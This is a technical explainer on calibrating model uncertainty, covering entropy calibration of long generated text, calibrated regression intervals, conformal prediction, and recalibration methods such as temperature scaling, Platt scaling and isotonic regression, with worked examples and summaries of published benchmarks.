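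No study appears to have directly tested how training set size affects semantic calibration. Such a test would fine-tune one base model on training sets of several sizes, keep the number of steps fixed and measure ECE on sampled answers. Until one exists, a team that has a few hundred written answers and needs calibrated confidence should prefer a short supervised run to preference training, and check the result on held-out questions.

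### Entropy and errors in longer text

Grouping answers by meaning works less well for a story or a report, because hardly any two samples have the same content. Entropy calibration avoids grouping altogether. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model calibrated in this sense when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\ln \hat p(\hat Y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\ln \hat p(Y)\bigr],$$

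where p̂ is the model, Ŷ is text it generates and Y is text from people. The left side is the model's entropy, or the log loss it would have if its own probabilities were right. The right side is its actual log loss. For the two-label model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time, the entropy is 0.611 and the log loss 0.696. An overconfident model thus has too little entropy, and its text tends to be repetitive. A model with too much entropy tends to produce incoherent text.

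Long texts generated by base models have too much entropy, and the excess grows with length. The models are trained only to continue human text, but in use they continue their own output, so an odd word makes the next prediction harder and leads to more odd words. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, about 10% of texts will have derailed after 100 tokens and 64% after 1,024. Short answers end before many errors can build up, which may be why the same kind of model can be well calibrated on them.

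Cao and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how quickly more data would help. They assume that text derails when the model generates a token it saw only once in training, and that the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With m training tokens, the probability of generating such a rare token is then proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

Human text has many rare words, and α is close to 1. For WritingPrompts, a collection of stories, α is 1.114, so the predicted exponent is −0.10. Ten times as much data would then reduce the error by only 21%, and reducing it tenfold would take 10 billion times as much. For computer code, α is 1.5 and the predicted exponent is −0.33, so a tenfold reduction would take about 1,000 times as much data.

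They then measured the error in base models with up to 72 billion parameters as the models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and code for up to 1,024 tokens. For the two kinds of prose, the exponents relating error to model size were around 0.0 in the older Llama 2 and Pythia families and −0.13 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For code, they were about −0.2 in the older families and −0.35 in the newer ones. These results roughly agree with the prediction, but three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation. The newer families may also have improved because of better training data.

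Instruction tuning and a lower sampling temperature both reduce entropy, which explains how chatbots can write long, coherent texts. Both also raise the log loss on human text, because the model gives less probability to wordings that people use. The largest instruction-tuned models now have too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction could in theory fix the entropy without raising log loss, but it would be impractical to run because it would have to predict the entropy of the rest of the text after every possible next token. Even perfect entropy calibration wouldn't give a reader the probability that a particular statement is true.

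## Regression: when the prediction is a number

A model that predicts a price or a delivery time can express its uncertainty as an interval. It is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, its 50% intervals 50% of the time, and so on for every level. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, define this with quantiles. For an input X, the model's p-quantile, written F_X⁻¹(p), is the value below which the truth should fall with probability p. Calibration requires

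$$P\bigl(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

### Calibration error, width and proper scores

To measure miscalibration, Kuleshov and colleagues choose m levels p_j and find the share p̂_j of true values that fall below each p_j-quantile. Their calibration error is

$$\text{cal} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(p_j - \hat p_j)^2,$$

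with all the weights w_j set to 1 in their experiments. It isn't comparable with a classifier's ECE, because it squares the gaps and adds them up instead of averaging them. If the observed share is off by 0.10 at every level, the error is 0.10 with ten levels and 0.20 with twenty. ECE also checks groups of predictions with similar confidence, whereas this measure pools all predictions at each level.

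Measuring coverage over all predictions together can hide large calibration errors within groups. Suppose a model's price errors have a standard deviation of 10,000 euros for flats and 30,000 for houses, and half of the sales are flats. An interval of 38,400 euros either side of every prediction covers 90% of all sales, but it covers nearly all the flats and only 80% of the houses. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) shows that even random uncertainty estimates, unrelated to the real uncertainty, can be almost perfectly calibrated when calibration is defined by overall coverage. A team should therefore also check coverage for each group that matters to it.

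Very wide intervals can also be well calibrated. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025) compared a fine-tuned Mistral 7B with a method that looks up the prices of similar products. On Amazon products, the gap between stated and observed quantile levels averaged 0.01 for the lookup method and 0.04 for Mistral. But the width of the lookup method's 95% intervals averaged about six times the product's price, compared with 0.9 times for Mistral.

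A proper score penalises both problems. Log loss works for numbers if the model gives a probability density, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the model's whole cumulative distribution F with the true value y:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \bigl(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

The interval score of a single interval at level 1 − α is its width plus 2/α times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. A 90% interval from 100 to 140 euros scores 40 if it contains the true price and 240 if the true price is 150 euros. Lower is better for all three scores.

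### Why few training points give narrow intervals

The effect of a small sample already appears without any inputs. Suppose a team draws n values from a Gaussian distribution and estimates its mean and its maximum-likelihood standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by n. It then states a 90% interval of 1.645 estimated standard deviations either side of the estimated mean. The probability that this interval contains a new value is

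$$P\!\left(|T_{n-1}| < 1.645\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n+1}}\right),$$

where T follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Points used | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 90% |

The estimated mean is closer to the sample than the true mean is, so the estimated spread is too small on average. An interval built from these estimates also ignores the error in the mean. With Gaussian data, a wider interval based on the t distribution corrects both problems exactly.

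A neural network has no such formula, and it can fit its training points far more closely than a single mean can. Many regression networks output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input, and training minimises the Gaussian log loss:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a fixed μ, the loss on one example is lowest when σ² equals the squared error (y − μ)². As the network fits its training points more closely, these errors shrink, and so does the variance that minimizes the training loss. If the errors reach zero, the loss has no minimum, because a smaller variance always lowers it. Suppose the typical error is 2 on the training points and 5 on new ones. A network that has learned σ = 2 gives 90% intervals that extend 3.3 either side of μ, which cover only 49% of new values.

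More data doesn't always solve the problem. In *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, Wu and Politis (2025) used neural networks to estimate the mean and variance of simulated data and built 95% Gaussian intervals from these estimates. In five of six settings, the intervals covered too few new values, and coverage hardly changed between 2,000 and 10,000 training points. They attribute the low coverage to ignoring the error in the networks' estimates and, in some settings, to errors that weren't Gaussian.

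Vedula and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by training the network to output 200 quantiles. For the 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 for each euro the prediction is too low and 0.05 for each euro it is too high. Minimizing this loss also encourages overfitting, because the loss on a training example is lowest when every quantile equals the known price.

### How text generators predict numbers

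A text generator writes a number digit by digit, so its token probabilities define a distribution over numbers. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the first decimal digit selects one of ten equal ranges, and the next digit selects one of ten equal parts of that range. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) uses a format that also covers very large and very small numbers. In this format, 72.5 is written as a plus sign, an exponent of −1 and the digits 7, 2 and 5, meaning 725 × 10⁻¹.

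Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, worked out how much detail such a model can learn from N examples. For a smooth density f on the range 0 to 1, with no inputs and k binary digits, the expected squared error of the learned density is approximately

$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy + \frac{2^k}{N}.$$

The first term comes from rounding, and the second from having few examples for each possible number. With 1,024 examples, the second term is 0.03 for five digits and 1.0 for ten. In Song and Bahri's experiments with 1,024 examples and more than nine digits, the error was lower than the formula predicts. They suggest that their small network tends to learn smooth distributions instead of fitting the noise.

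That tendency may not protect a large model fine-tuned for many passes, which can become overconfident about numbers as well as labels. Writing numbers as digits may still be safer than using a Gaussian output. On 11 datasets, Song and Bahri's digit models always had an average log loss below 0.7, while a network that output a mixture of Gaussians had average losses from 0.05 to 7.49. Song and Bahri don't give a cause, but Gaussians that are too narrow would produce such high losses.

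The usual way to turn these probabilities into an interval is to sample many numbers and take their quantiles. Song and Bahri found that a sampling temperature of about 1.0 matched the true distribution best. A lower temperature removes odd outliers but makes the interval too narrow. Estimating the ends of the interval also takes many samples. With only 20, the range from the smallest to the largest covers on average about 90% of the model's own distribution.

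Sampling is slow because every number takes several passes through the model. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small networks to take the language model's internal state after a single pass and predict the quantiles of 100 samples. The predicted quantiles reproduce the model's own distribution, including any overconfidence, with less computation.

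For closed models, a team can simply ask for a lower and an upper bound.

### Measured coverage with and without training data

Few studies both vary the training size and measure calibration. Vedula and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but report only the price errors for those runs. Mistral's average error on Amazon products fell from 40% to 24% of the price as the training set grew.

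Their calibration results come from three datasets that differ greatly in size but also in the goods they contain. The table shows the average gap between stated and observed quantile levels.

| Fine-tuned model | Amazon products, 500,000 examples | Used cars, 350,000 | Boats, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.076 |
| XLM-RoBERTa Large | 0.040 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| Qwen 500M | 0.055 | 0.160 | 0.257 |
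| Phi 3B | 0.041 | 0.395 | 0.453 |

Vedula and colleagues conclude that more data gives better distributions. The evidence for calibration is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because XLM-RoBERTa was much better calibrated on boats than on used cars, even though it had only a small fraction of the data for boats. Boat prices may also be harder to predict for reasons other than the amount of data.

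There is more evidence on models that state intervals without any training on the task. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for the order of magnitude of quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for population statistics. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked another 11 to forecast figures in the news and let them search older articles first.

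| Task | Level requested | Share of intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude, GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% |
| Orders of magnitude, GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% |
| Population statistics, 11 models | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| News forecasts, 11 models | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |

GPT-4o-mini's coverage barely changed when the requested level rose from 90% to 99%, so asking for a higher level cannot replace a correction. Using the probabilities of its number tokens to form the intervals raised coverage at the 90% level to 85%. But the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 because the added width outweighed the gain in coverage.

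The very low coverage on population statistics may partly come from the wording of the prompts. They asked for a percentage with a "95% confidence interval", which could be read as the sampling error of a survey rather than the model's uncertainty about the answer. Larger models had higher coverage. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort had no consistent effect on coverage.

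In the news forecasts, newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. A business that forecasts both unit prices and total sales should therefore check coverage separately for each.

### Scaling the spread

All three of the following corrections need held-out examples, because errors on the training points are too small. The simplest correction multiplies every stated standard deviation by one number, much as temperature scaling does for logits. For Gaussian errors, the best factor on n held-out points is

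$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain only 70% of the true values. A Gaussian 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, and a 70% interval extends 1.036. The stated standard deviation is therefore too small by a factor of 1.645/1.036, or 1.59. For a prediction of 200 with a stated standard deviation of 10, multiplying the standard deviation by 1.59 widens the 90% interval from 184–216 to 174–226. If the errors are Gaussian and every stated standard deviation is too small by the same factor, this multiplication corrects the intervals at all levels.

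About 50 held-out points are enough for a usable estimate of s. Its standard error is then about 10%, and an s that is 10% too low or too high changes the coverage of a 90% interval to 86% or 93%. With 200 points, the standard error is 5%. A single outlier can change s by more than this. Among 50 points, one error of ten stated standard deviations adds 2 to s², which would raise s from 1 to 1.7 and make a well-calibrated model's intervals far too wide.

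Some models need a different form of this correction. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, predicted properties of possible drugs, such as how quickly the body clears them. They set aside about 20% of each training set for the correction. For models that gave no uncertainty, they used one constant spread. For ensembles, whose members' disagreement doesn't include noise in the measurements, they mostly added a fixed variance instead of multiplying. LightGBM, a decision-tree method with a constant spread, had the best 90% interval score on three of nine regression datasets, so a separate spread for each input isn't always necessary.

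### Recalibrating the quantiles

Isotonic recalibration, from Kuleshov and colleagues, also corrects the shape of the distribution. For each held-out point, the method computes F(y), the level at which the true value fell in the model's predicted distribution. It then fits a rising curve R that maps each level to the share of held-out points at or below it. If only 80 of 100 true values fall below the model's 95% quantile, recalibration relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. The new 95% quantile is at a higher level of the original distribution, perhaps 99.5%.

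This takes more data than estimating a single factor. A standard bound for independent points requires about 185 of them to keep the whole curve within 0.10 of the truth with 95% probability, and about 740 to keep it within 0.05. The ends of a 90% interval are especially uncertain, because only about five of 100 held-out points fall beyond each end.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples. It reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight, for example from 0.102 to 0.021 on car fuel consumption. For Bayesian linear regression, which was often better calibrated to begin with, the error rose slightly on two datasets. To avoid losing training data, they suggest splitting the data into K parts, training K models that each leave out a different part, correcting each model on the part it hasn't seen, and averaging the models'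 outputs.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction corrects an interval without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. In the version used by Epstein and colleagues, each held-out point gets a score for how far the truth y lies outside the model's interval, which is negative if it lies inside:

$$s_i = \max\{L_i - y_i,\; y_i - U_i\}.$$

The team sorts the n scores, takes the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, and moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. With 50 points and a 90% target, it takes the 46th smallest score. If new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, the intervals cover at least 90% of them on average, even if the model is poor. On GPT-4o-mini's estimates, the correction improved the interval score from 27.9 to 20.8 at the 90% level and from 238 to 109 at the 99% level.

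A finite 90% interval requires at least nine held-out points, and a 95% interval requires 19. The coverage guarantee holds on average, including over possible calibration sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) explains that the coverage from any one set follows a beta distribution.

| Held-out points | Standard deviation of coverage around 90% |
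|---|---|
| 9 | 9 points |
| 50 | 4 points |
| 200 | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 point |

With nine points, one team in 20 would end up with coverage below 72%. In tests on physics simulations, *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) found that coverage settled with at least 50 calibration samples, and the intervals kept narrowing as more were added. With 50 points and Gaussian errors, coverage after scaling the spread would vary by about three percentage points, so dropping the Gaussian assumption reduces precision only slightly.

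The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the training set. In *CLAPS* (2025), conformal intervals covered close to 90% of new values whether the model had 100, 250 or 500 training examples. A poorly trained model usually has larger errors, so its intervals have to be wider to keep the same coverage.

Adding the same amount to every interval works badly when the quantities range from fractions to thousands. Hobor and colleagues therefore divided each error by the width of the model's interval and multiplied the widths by the resulting factor. This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. They flagged groups with fewer than 15 calibration points as too small, but a 95% target needs at least 19, so some groups they accepted may have had no coverage guarantee.

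Conformal coverage is also an average over all inputs. In the earlier example, the intervals for houses could still cover only 80% of sales after the correction. Multiplying the widths would help only if the model already gave houses wider intervals than flats.

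## The standard recalibration methods

To recalibrate a classifier, a team leaves the trained model unchanged and fits a function that turns its probabilities into better calibrated ones. The simplest function has one fitted number, like the factor that widens a regression model's intervals, while the most flexible ones have thousands.

### How to fit a correction

The procedure is almost the same for every method:

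1. Run the finished model on labelled examples kept out of training, and save the log probability of each label.
2. Choose the correction's numbers to minimise log loss on those examples. Histogram binning and isotonic regression minimise squared error instead.
3. Compare log loss or the Brier score before and after the correction on other labelled examples. If the score is no better, keep the original probabilities.

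The training examples are unsuitable for the first step, because a network that has fitted them all can always lower its loss on them by becoming more confident.

The last step also catches software errors. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs for temperature scaling in 1,365 experiments on tabular data. Two of them lowered the average log loss, by 0.012 and 0.015. The third, Guo and colleagues' original program, raised it by 0.028 because its search for the best temperature did not converge properly. Its developers have since fixed the fault.

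The table lists the standard methods. K is the number of labels, and z is the vector of log probabilities of all the labels for one text. The last four methods are for tasks with two labels. In those rows, p is the probability of "yes", s is its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ is the logistic function, which converts log odds to a probability.

| Method | Corrected probability | Fitted numbers | What it can repair | Can change the chosen label |
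|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax(z/T) | 1 | Overall over- or underconfidence | No |
| Bias only | softmax(z + b) | K | Wrong class frequencies | Yes |
| One scale, a bias per class | softmax(αz + b) | K + 1 | Both of these | Yes |
| Vector scaling | softmax of a_k z_k + b_k | 2K | Also overconfidence that differs between classes | Yes |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | softmax(Wz + b) | K(K + 1) | Also regular confusion between particular classes | Yes |
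| Platt scaling | σ(αs + b) | 2 | Overconfidence and wrong class frequencies | Yes |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | 3 | Also errors that differ between low and high probabilities | Yes |
| Histogram binning | Share of "yes" in p's bin | One per bin | Errors of any shape, coarsely | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | Step function of p that never falls | One per step | Errors of any shape that preserve the order | Yes |

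One of the K biases is always redundant, because adding the same amount to every label's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Temperature scaling gives identical results with log probabilities and logits, so it works on a text generator's renormalised label probabilities. Log probabilities are the safer input for vector scaling. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the original probabilities, but vector scaling multiplies each label's logit by a different amount, which turns the constant into a difference between labels. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, compared both inputs on image networks with 1,000 classes. With raw logits, vector scaling did much worse and never improved on the original model.

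### Temperature scaling by hand

With two labels, only the gap g between the two logits matters:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

A gap of 3 gives a confidence of 0.953. Suppose that answers with this gap are right only 80% of the time. Their odds of being right are 4 to 1, so the gap should be ln 4, or 1.386. The temperature that achieves this is

$$T = \frac{3}{\ln 4} \approx 2.16.$$

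Dividing by 2.16 lowers the confidence to 0.80 and the log loss on these answers from 0.649 to 0.500.

The same temperature applies to every other answer. A gap of 1 now gives a confidence of 0.61 instead of 0.73, and a gap of 6 gives 0.94 instead of 0.998. If answers with a gap of 6 are right 99% of the time, the correction has made them underconfident. When the gaps vary, minimising log loss gives a compromise temperature. This temperature is easy to compute because the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

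Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the best temperature, the log loss equals the model's average entropy, which is the log loss it would have if its probabilities were right. In the example, the correction raises the entropy from 0.191 to 0.500 and lowers the log loss from 0.649 to 0.500.

Another way to set the temperature is to make mean confidence equal to accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro cite results in which this method does about as well as minimising log loss. But it can fail badly when the model is biased towards one label. In the earlier film review example, it would make every probability 50%.

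### What a temperature leaves alone

Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature makes the model less certain about each text by every common measure of uncertainty. The resulting distribution also has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original of any distribution with its entropy.

Temperature scaling never changes the chosen label, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits with this property. A more flexible correction must therefore change the label for some inputs or be non-linear in the logits.

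Temperature scaling can change the average probability a model gives a class, and not always towards an even split. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.999 for 40% of reviews and 0.167 for the rest, an average of 50%. A temperature of 2 changes these values to 0.969 and 0.309, which raises the average to 57%. A company that estimates its share of positive reviews by averaging probabilities should check the average again after recalibration.

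With two labels, a temperature also keeps all the texts in the same order of confidence, but with three or more, the order may change. For example, a text with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% ranks above one with 58%, 41% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, their top probabilities become 46% and 51%, so a rule that sends the texts with the lowest top probabilities to a human would now send the first text before the second.

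For a text generator, a team should apply the fitted temperature to the label probabilities rather than to each token during sampling. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which raising the sampling temperature makes the whole output more predictable. In their example, the most likely first token leads to an uncertain second one, and the higher temperature shifts probability towards a first token whose continuation is nearly certain.

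### Adding a bias

Platt scaling adds a bias to the scale:

$$q = \sigma(\alpha s + b).$$

A model may need both. Suppose again that half of a set of film reviews read as favourable and 80% of them are positive, while 20% of the other half are positive. The correct log odds of "positive" are 1.386 and −1.386. If overconfidence stretches these to 3 and −3, and a bias towards the word "positive" adds 2 to each, the model's log odds are 5 and −1.

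| Correction | P("positive"), favourable reviews | P("positive"), unfavourable reviews | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.13 | 0.760 |
| Best temperature (2.97) | 0.843 | 0.417 | 0.13 | 0.557 |
| Best bias (−2) | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.15 | 0.649 |
| Platt scaling (α = 0.46, b = −0.92) | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.00 | 0.500 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row. The temperature reduces the overconfidence, but the model still leans towards "positive". The bias removes this leaning but not the overconfidence, and it raises the ECE slightly because the two faults had partly cancelled each other on the unfavourable reviews.

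Applying a scale or a bias does not improve the ranking of texts in a two-label task. The reviews the model rates favourable still have the higher probability, and only a better model can pick out the fifth of them that are really negative.

Some software applies Platt scaling to the probability p instead of its log odds. No choice of α and b then reproduces the original probabilities, so the method distorts the predictions of a model that is already well calibrated. In *CalArena*'s tests on two-label image tasks, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.034 when applied to log odds and 0.011 when applied to probabilities.

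### More than two labels

With K labels, the direct extension of Platt scaling uses one scale for all classes and one bias per class. Relative calibration loss, which Ferrer and Ramos recommend as a measure, uses a correction of this form. When the biases minimise log loss, each label's average corrected probability equals its frequency in the calibration set, so that set must have the same mix of classes as the texts the model will classify in use. A team without labelled examples can estimate only the biases, using the methods described earlier for prompted models.

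Vector scaling gives each class its own scale as well, so it can lower the confidence in "politics" without affecting "sport". Matrix scaling lets the score of each label depend on the log probabilities of all the others. If a news classifier often calls business articles "politics", with "business" as a fairly probable second choice, the matrix can learn to move probability from "politics" to "business".

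This flexibility is risky with many labels. For the 77 labels of Banking77, vector scaling fits 154 parameters and matrix scaling fits 6,006. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* reports that, for five networks on a 100-label image task, temperature scaling lowered each network's log loss by 0.13 to 0.96, while ordinary matrix scaling raised it by 8 to 38.

Dirichlet calibration applies the same matrix to log probabilities and penalises large biases and large weights between different labels. On the image task it still raised the log loss of all five networks, by between 0.17 and 1.20. The paper's own method, structured matrix scaling, fits a temperature first, then penalises departures from it more strongly when there are few calibration examples or many labels. It lowered the log loss of every network by at least as much as temperature scaling did. Over the 1,365 tabular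 experiments, its average reduction was 0.021, compared with 0.015 for the best of the temperature scaling programs.

### Curves and steps

Beta calibration is Platt scaling with separate weights for ln p and ln(1 − p), so it can correct high and low probabilities differently. If a and b are equal, the two methods are the same. Suppose a filter for harmful messages is too confident only when it assigns a high probability of harm. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, beta calibration lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.91 and leaves 0.01 unchanged. It also lowers 0.50 to 0.41, whereas Platt scaling with the same results at 0.99 and 0.01 would lower it to 0.24.

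Histogram binning sorts the calibration examples into bins by predicted probability, then gives each new text the share of "yes" examples in its bin as its recalibrated probability. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error, but all texts in a bin get the same probability. By chance, a higher bin can also have a lower share of "yes" than the one below it, which reverses the order of texts in the two bins.

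Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, using the calibration data to determine where the steps go. Suppose five calibration examples have probabilities of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and their true answers are no, yes, no, yes and yes. The yes at 0.70 followed by the no at 0.80 would make the function decrease, so the method merges those two examples and gives both a value of 0.50. The corrected probabilities are 0, 0.50, 0.50, 1 and 1.

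Isotonic regression can assign the same probability to texts that the model scored differently. For this reason, *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that it can disrupt the ranking of examples when the calibration set is small. Its probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 are more dangerous, because a single wrong answer with a probability of 1 makes the log loss infinite. On two-label tabular tasks in *CalArena*, isotonic regression lowered the average Brier score by 0.002 but raised the average log loss by 0.16.

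A team can use a two-label method with more labels by fitting it separately to each label's probability, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Rescaling can undo part of the correction, and errors from the many separate fits accumulate. Histogram binning and isotonic regression, applied this way, both made the original models worse on image classification with 1,000 labels.

### Tests on tabular data and images

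*CalArena* compares the methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. The table gives the average reduction in Brier score, multiplied by 100, for three of its groups. Negative values mean the correction made the score worse.

| Method | Tabular data, 2 labels | Images, 2 labels | Tabular data, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 2.81 | 0.41 |
| Platt scaling, log odds | 0.30 | 3.39 | 0.50 |
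| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 3.17 | not tested |
| Vector scaling | not tested | not tested | 0.50 |
| Dirichlet calibration | not tested | not tested | 0.36 |
| Matrix scaling | not tested | not tested | −0.04 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 3.02 | 0.45 |
| Histogram binning, equal-count bins | −0.44 | 2.60 | −4.39 |

The starting model mattered more than the choice among the better methods. On the image tasks, every method in the table gave a clear improvement. On two-label tabular data, the margins of error were about 0.4 or more, so no gain was clearly different from zero. Overconfident fine-tuned text classifiers are probably more like the image networks, but *CalArena* includes no language models.

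Histogram binning with equal-count bins also shows why step 3 of the procedure uses a proper score. On the two-label tabular tasks, it reduced ECE more than any other method but had the worst Brier score. With more than two labels, it lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 kinds of model on other two-label tabular tasks. Beta calibration lowered log loss by 13.7% on average and improved it in 67% of cases. Platt scaling lowered it by 9.8% on average but helped in only half the cases, and isotonic regression raised it slightly. Some of the strongest models, such as the tree ensemble CatBoost, seldom benefited from any correction. Where correction made predictions worse, part of the reason may be that some training examples were set aside for calibration, while the uncorrected models were trained on all of them.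 A team with few labels must also decide whether holding some back for calibration is worth having fewer for training.

Temperature scaling also failed on tree ensembles trained with extra weight on the rare class in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of customers leaving a telephone company. The extra weight makes models overestimate the probability of the rare class. Platt scaling can correct this with its bias term, which temperature scaling lacks, and it roughly halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated models. Isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five models.

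For a fine-tuned text classifier, these results suggest starting with temperature scaling. A bias for each class is worth adding if the model's average probability for some class clearly differs from that class's frequency. The more flexible methods need a regularization penalty or many more labelled examples.

### Tests on language models

Nikas and colleagues compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression on the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B, before and after fine-tuning with LoRA. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA and open-ended questions from AmbigQA. They corrected only the confidence in the chosen answer, so none of the methods could change the answer itself.

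All four methods substantially reduced calibration error, though the uncorrected model left much room for improvement. On AmbigQA, it answered 57% of questions wrongly by exact match and had a smooth ECE of 0.543, so it must have been almost fully confident in all its answers. LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 questions lowered the smooth ECE to 0.127 before any recalibration.

Recalibrating the fine-tuned model often gave better results than recalibrating the original, though the gains from fine-tuning and recalibration weren't always additive. Fine-tuning can change how answers rank by confidence, whereas Platt scaling and beta calibration adjust the confidence scores but keep their order. But a team with 300 labels can't repeat that fine-tuning run, so recalibrating the original model may be more realistic.

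A single temperature may not suit a mixture of inputs. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fitted one correction across exam questions in 15 languages.

| Model and correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Aya, none | 24.4% | 0.305 |
| Aya, temperature scaling | 15.4% | 0.238 |
| Aya, isotonic regression | 9.2% | 0.220 |
| LLaMA3, none | 22.4% | 0.230 |
| LLaMA3, temperature scaling | 23.4% | 0.226 |
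| LLaMA3, isotonic regression | 20.2% | 0.226 |

Aya was overconfident in every language, with a mean confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%, so a single temperature helped. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English but mostly underconfident in other languages, so a single temperature that corrected the underconfidence would make it overconfident in English.

LLaMA3's ECE rose after temperature scaling, but this is weak evidence of harm because its Brier score improved slightly. Its ECEs also look too high. In Chinese, LLaMA3 was right 23.1% of the time, and its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Assigning every answer a confidence of 23.1% would give a Brier score of 0.178. The reported Brier score of 0.196 is therefore consistent with an ECE of up to roughly 13%, but the reported ECE is 41.9%. Averaging the bins without weighting them by size could produce a figure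 that high.

### Temperatures that depend on the input or task

Adaptive methods replace the fixed temperature with a small network that predicts one:

$$q(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{T(x)}\right).$$

The chosen label stays the same as long as T(x) is positive, but the ranking of texts by confidence can improve. If two texts both have a logit gap of 3 and the network assigns them temperatures of 1 and 3, their confidences become 0.95 and 0.73. A single temperature would give both texts the same confidence.

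Thermometer (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) sets one temperature for a whole task. Its network is trained on labelled examples from many other tasks to predict the best temperature from the language model's internal state. For a new task, Thermometer averages the network's predictions over unlabelled texts and applies the average to all of them. It needs no labels from the new task, but relies on that task resembling the earlier ones.

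Adaptive temperature scaling (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a temperature for each token the model generates. The network that predicts these temperatures learns from a general instruction-tuning dataset of prompts paired with reference answers, so the method doesn't need labels from the new task.

Both methods need access to the model's internal state, so they can't be used with most commercial chatbots. A few hundred labels are probably too few to train such a network from scratch, but enough to check whether an existing one improves log loss on the team's task. The network also works only with the language model it was trained on, so a team that switches models has to train or find a new network.

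## Fitting a correction when labels are scarce

A correction needs labelled examples that the model has not trained on, but a team with 300 labels needs all of them for fine-tuning. Fitting the correction on the training examples instead does almost nothing. Estienne and colleagues tried this with their fine-tuned language models and got the same results as with no correction, because the models' probabilities already matched the training labels.

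Holding out examples for recalibration leaves fewer for training. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) found that networks trained on 65% of the data and recalibrated on held-out examples were significantly better calibrated than networks trained and recalibrated on the same 80%. The networks with more training data had slightly better log loss and CRPS, but those differences were not significant.

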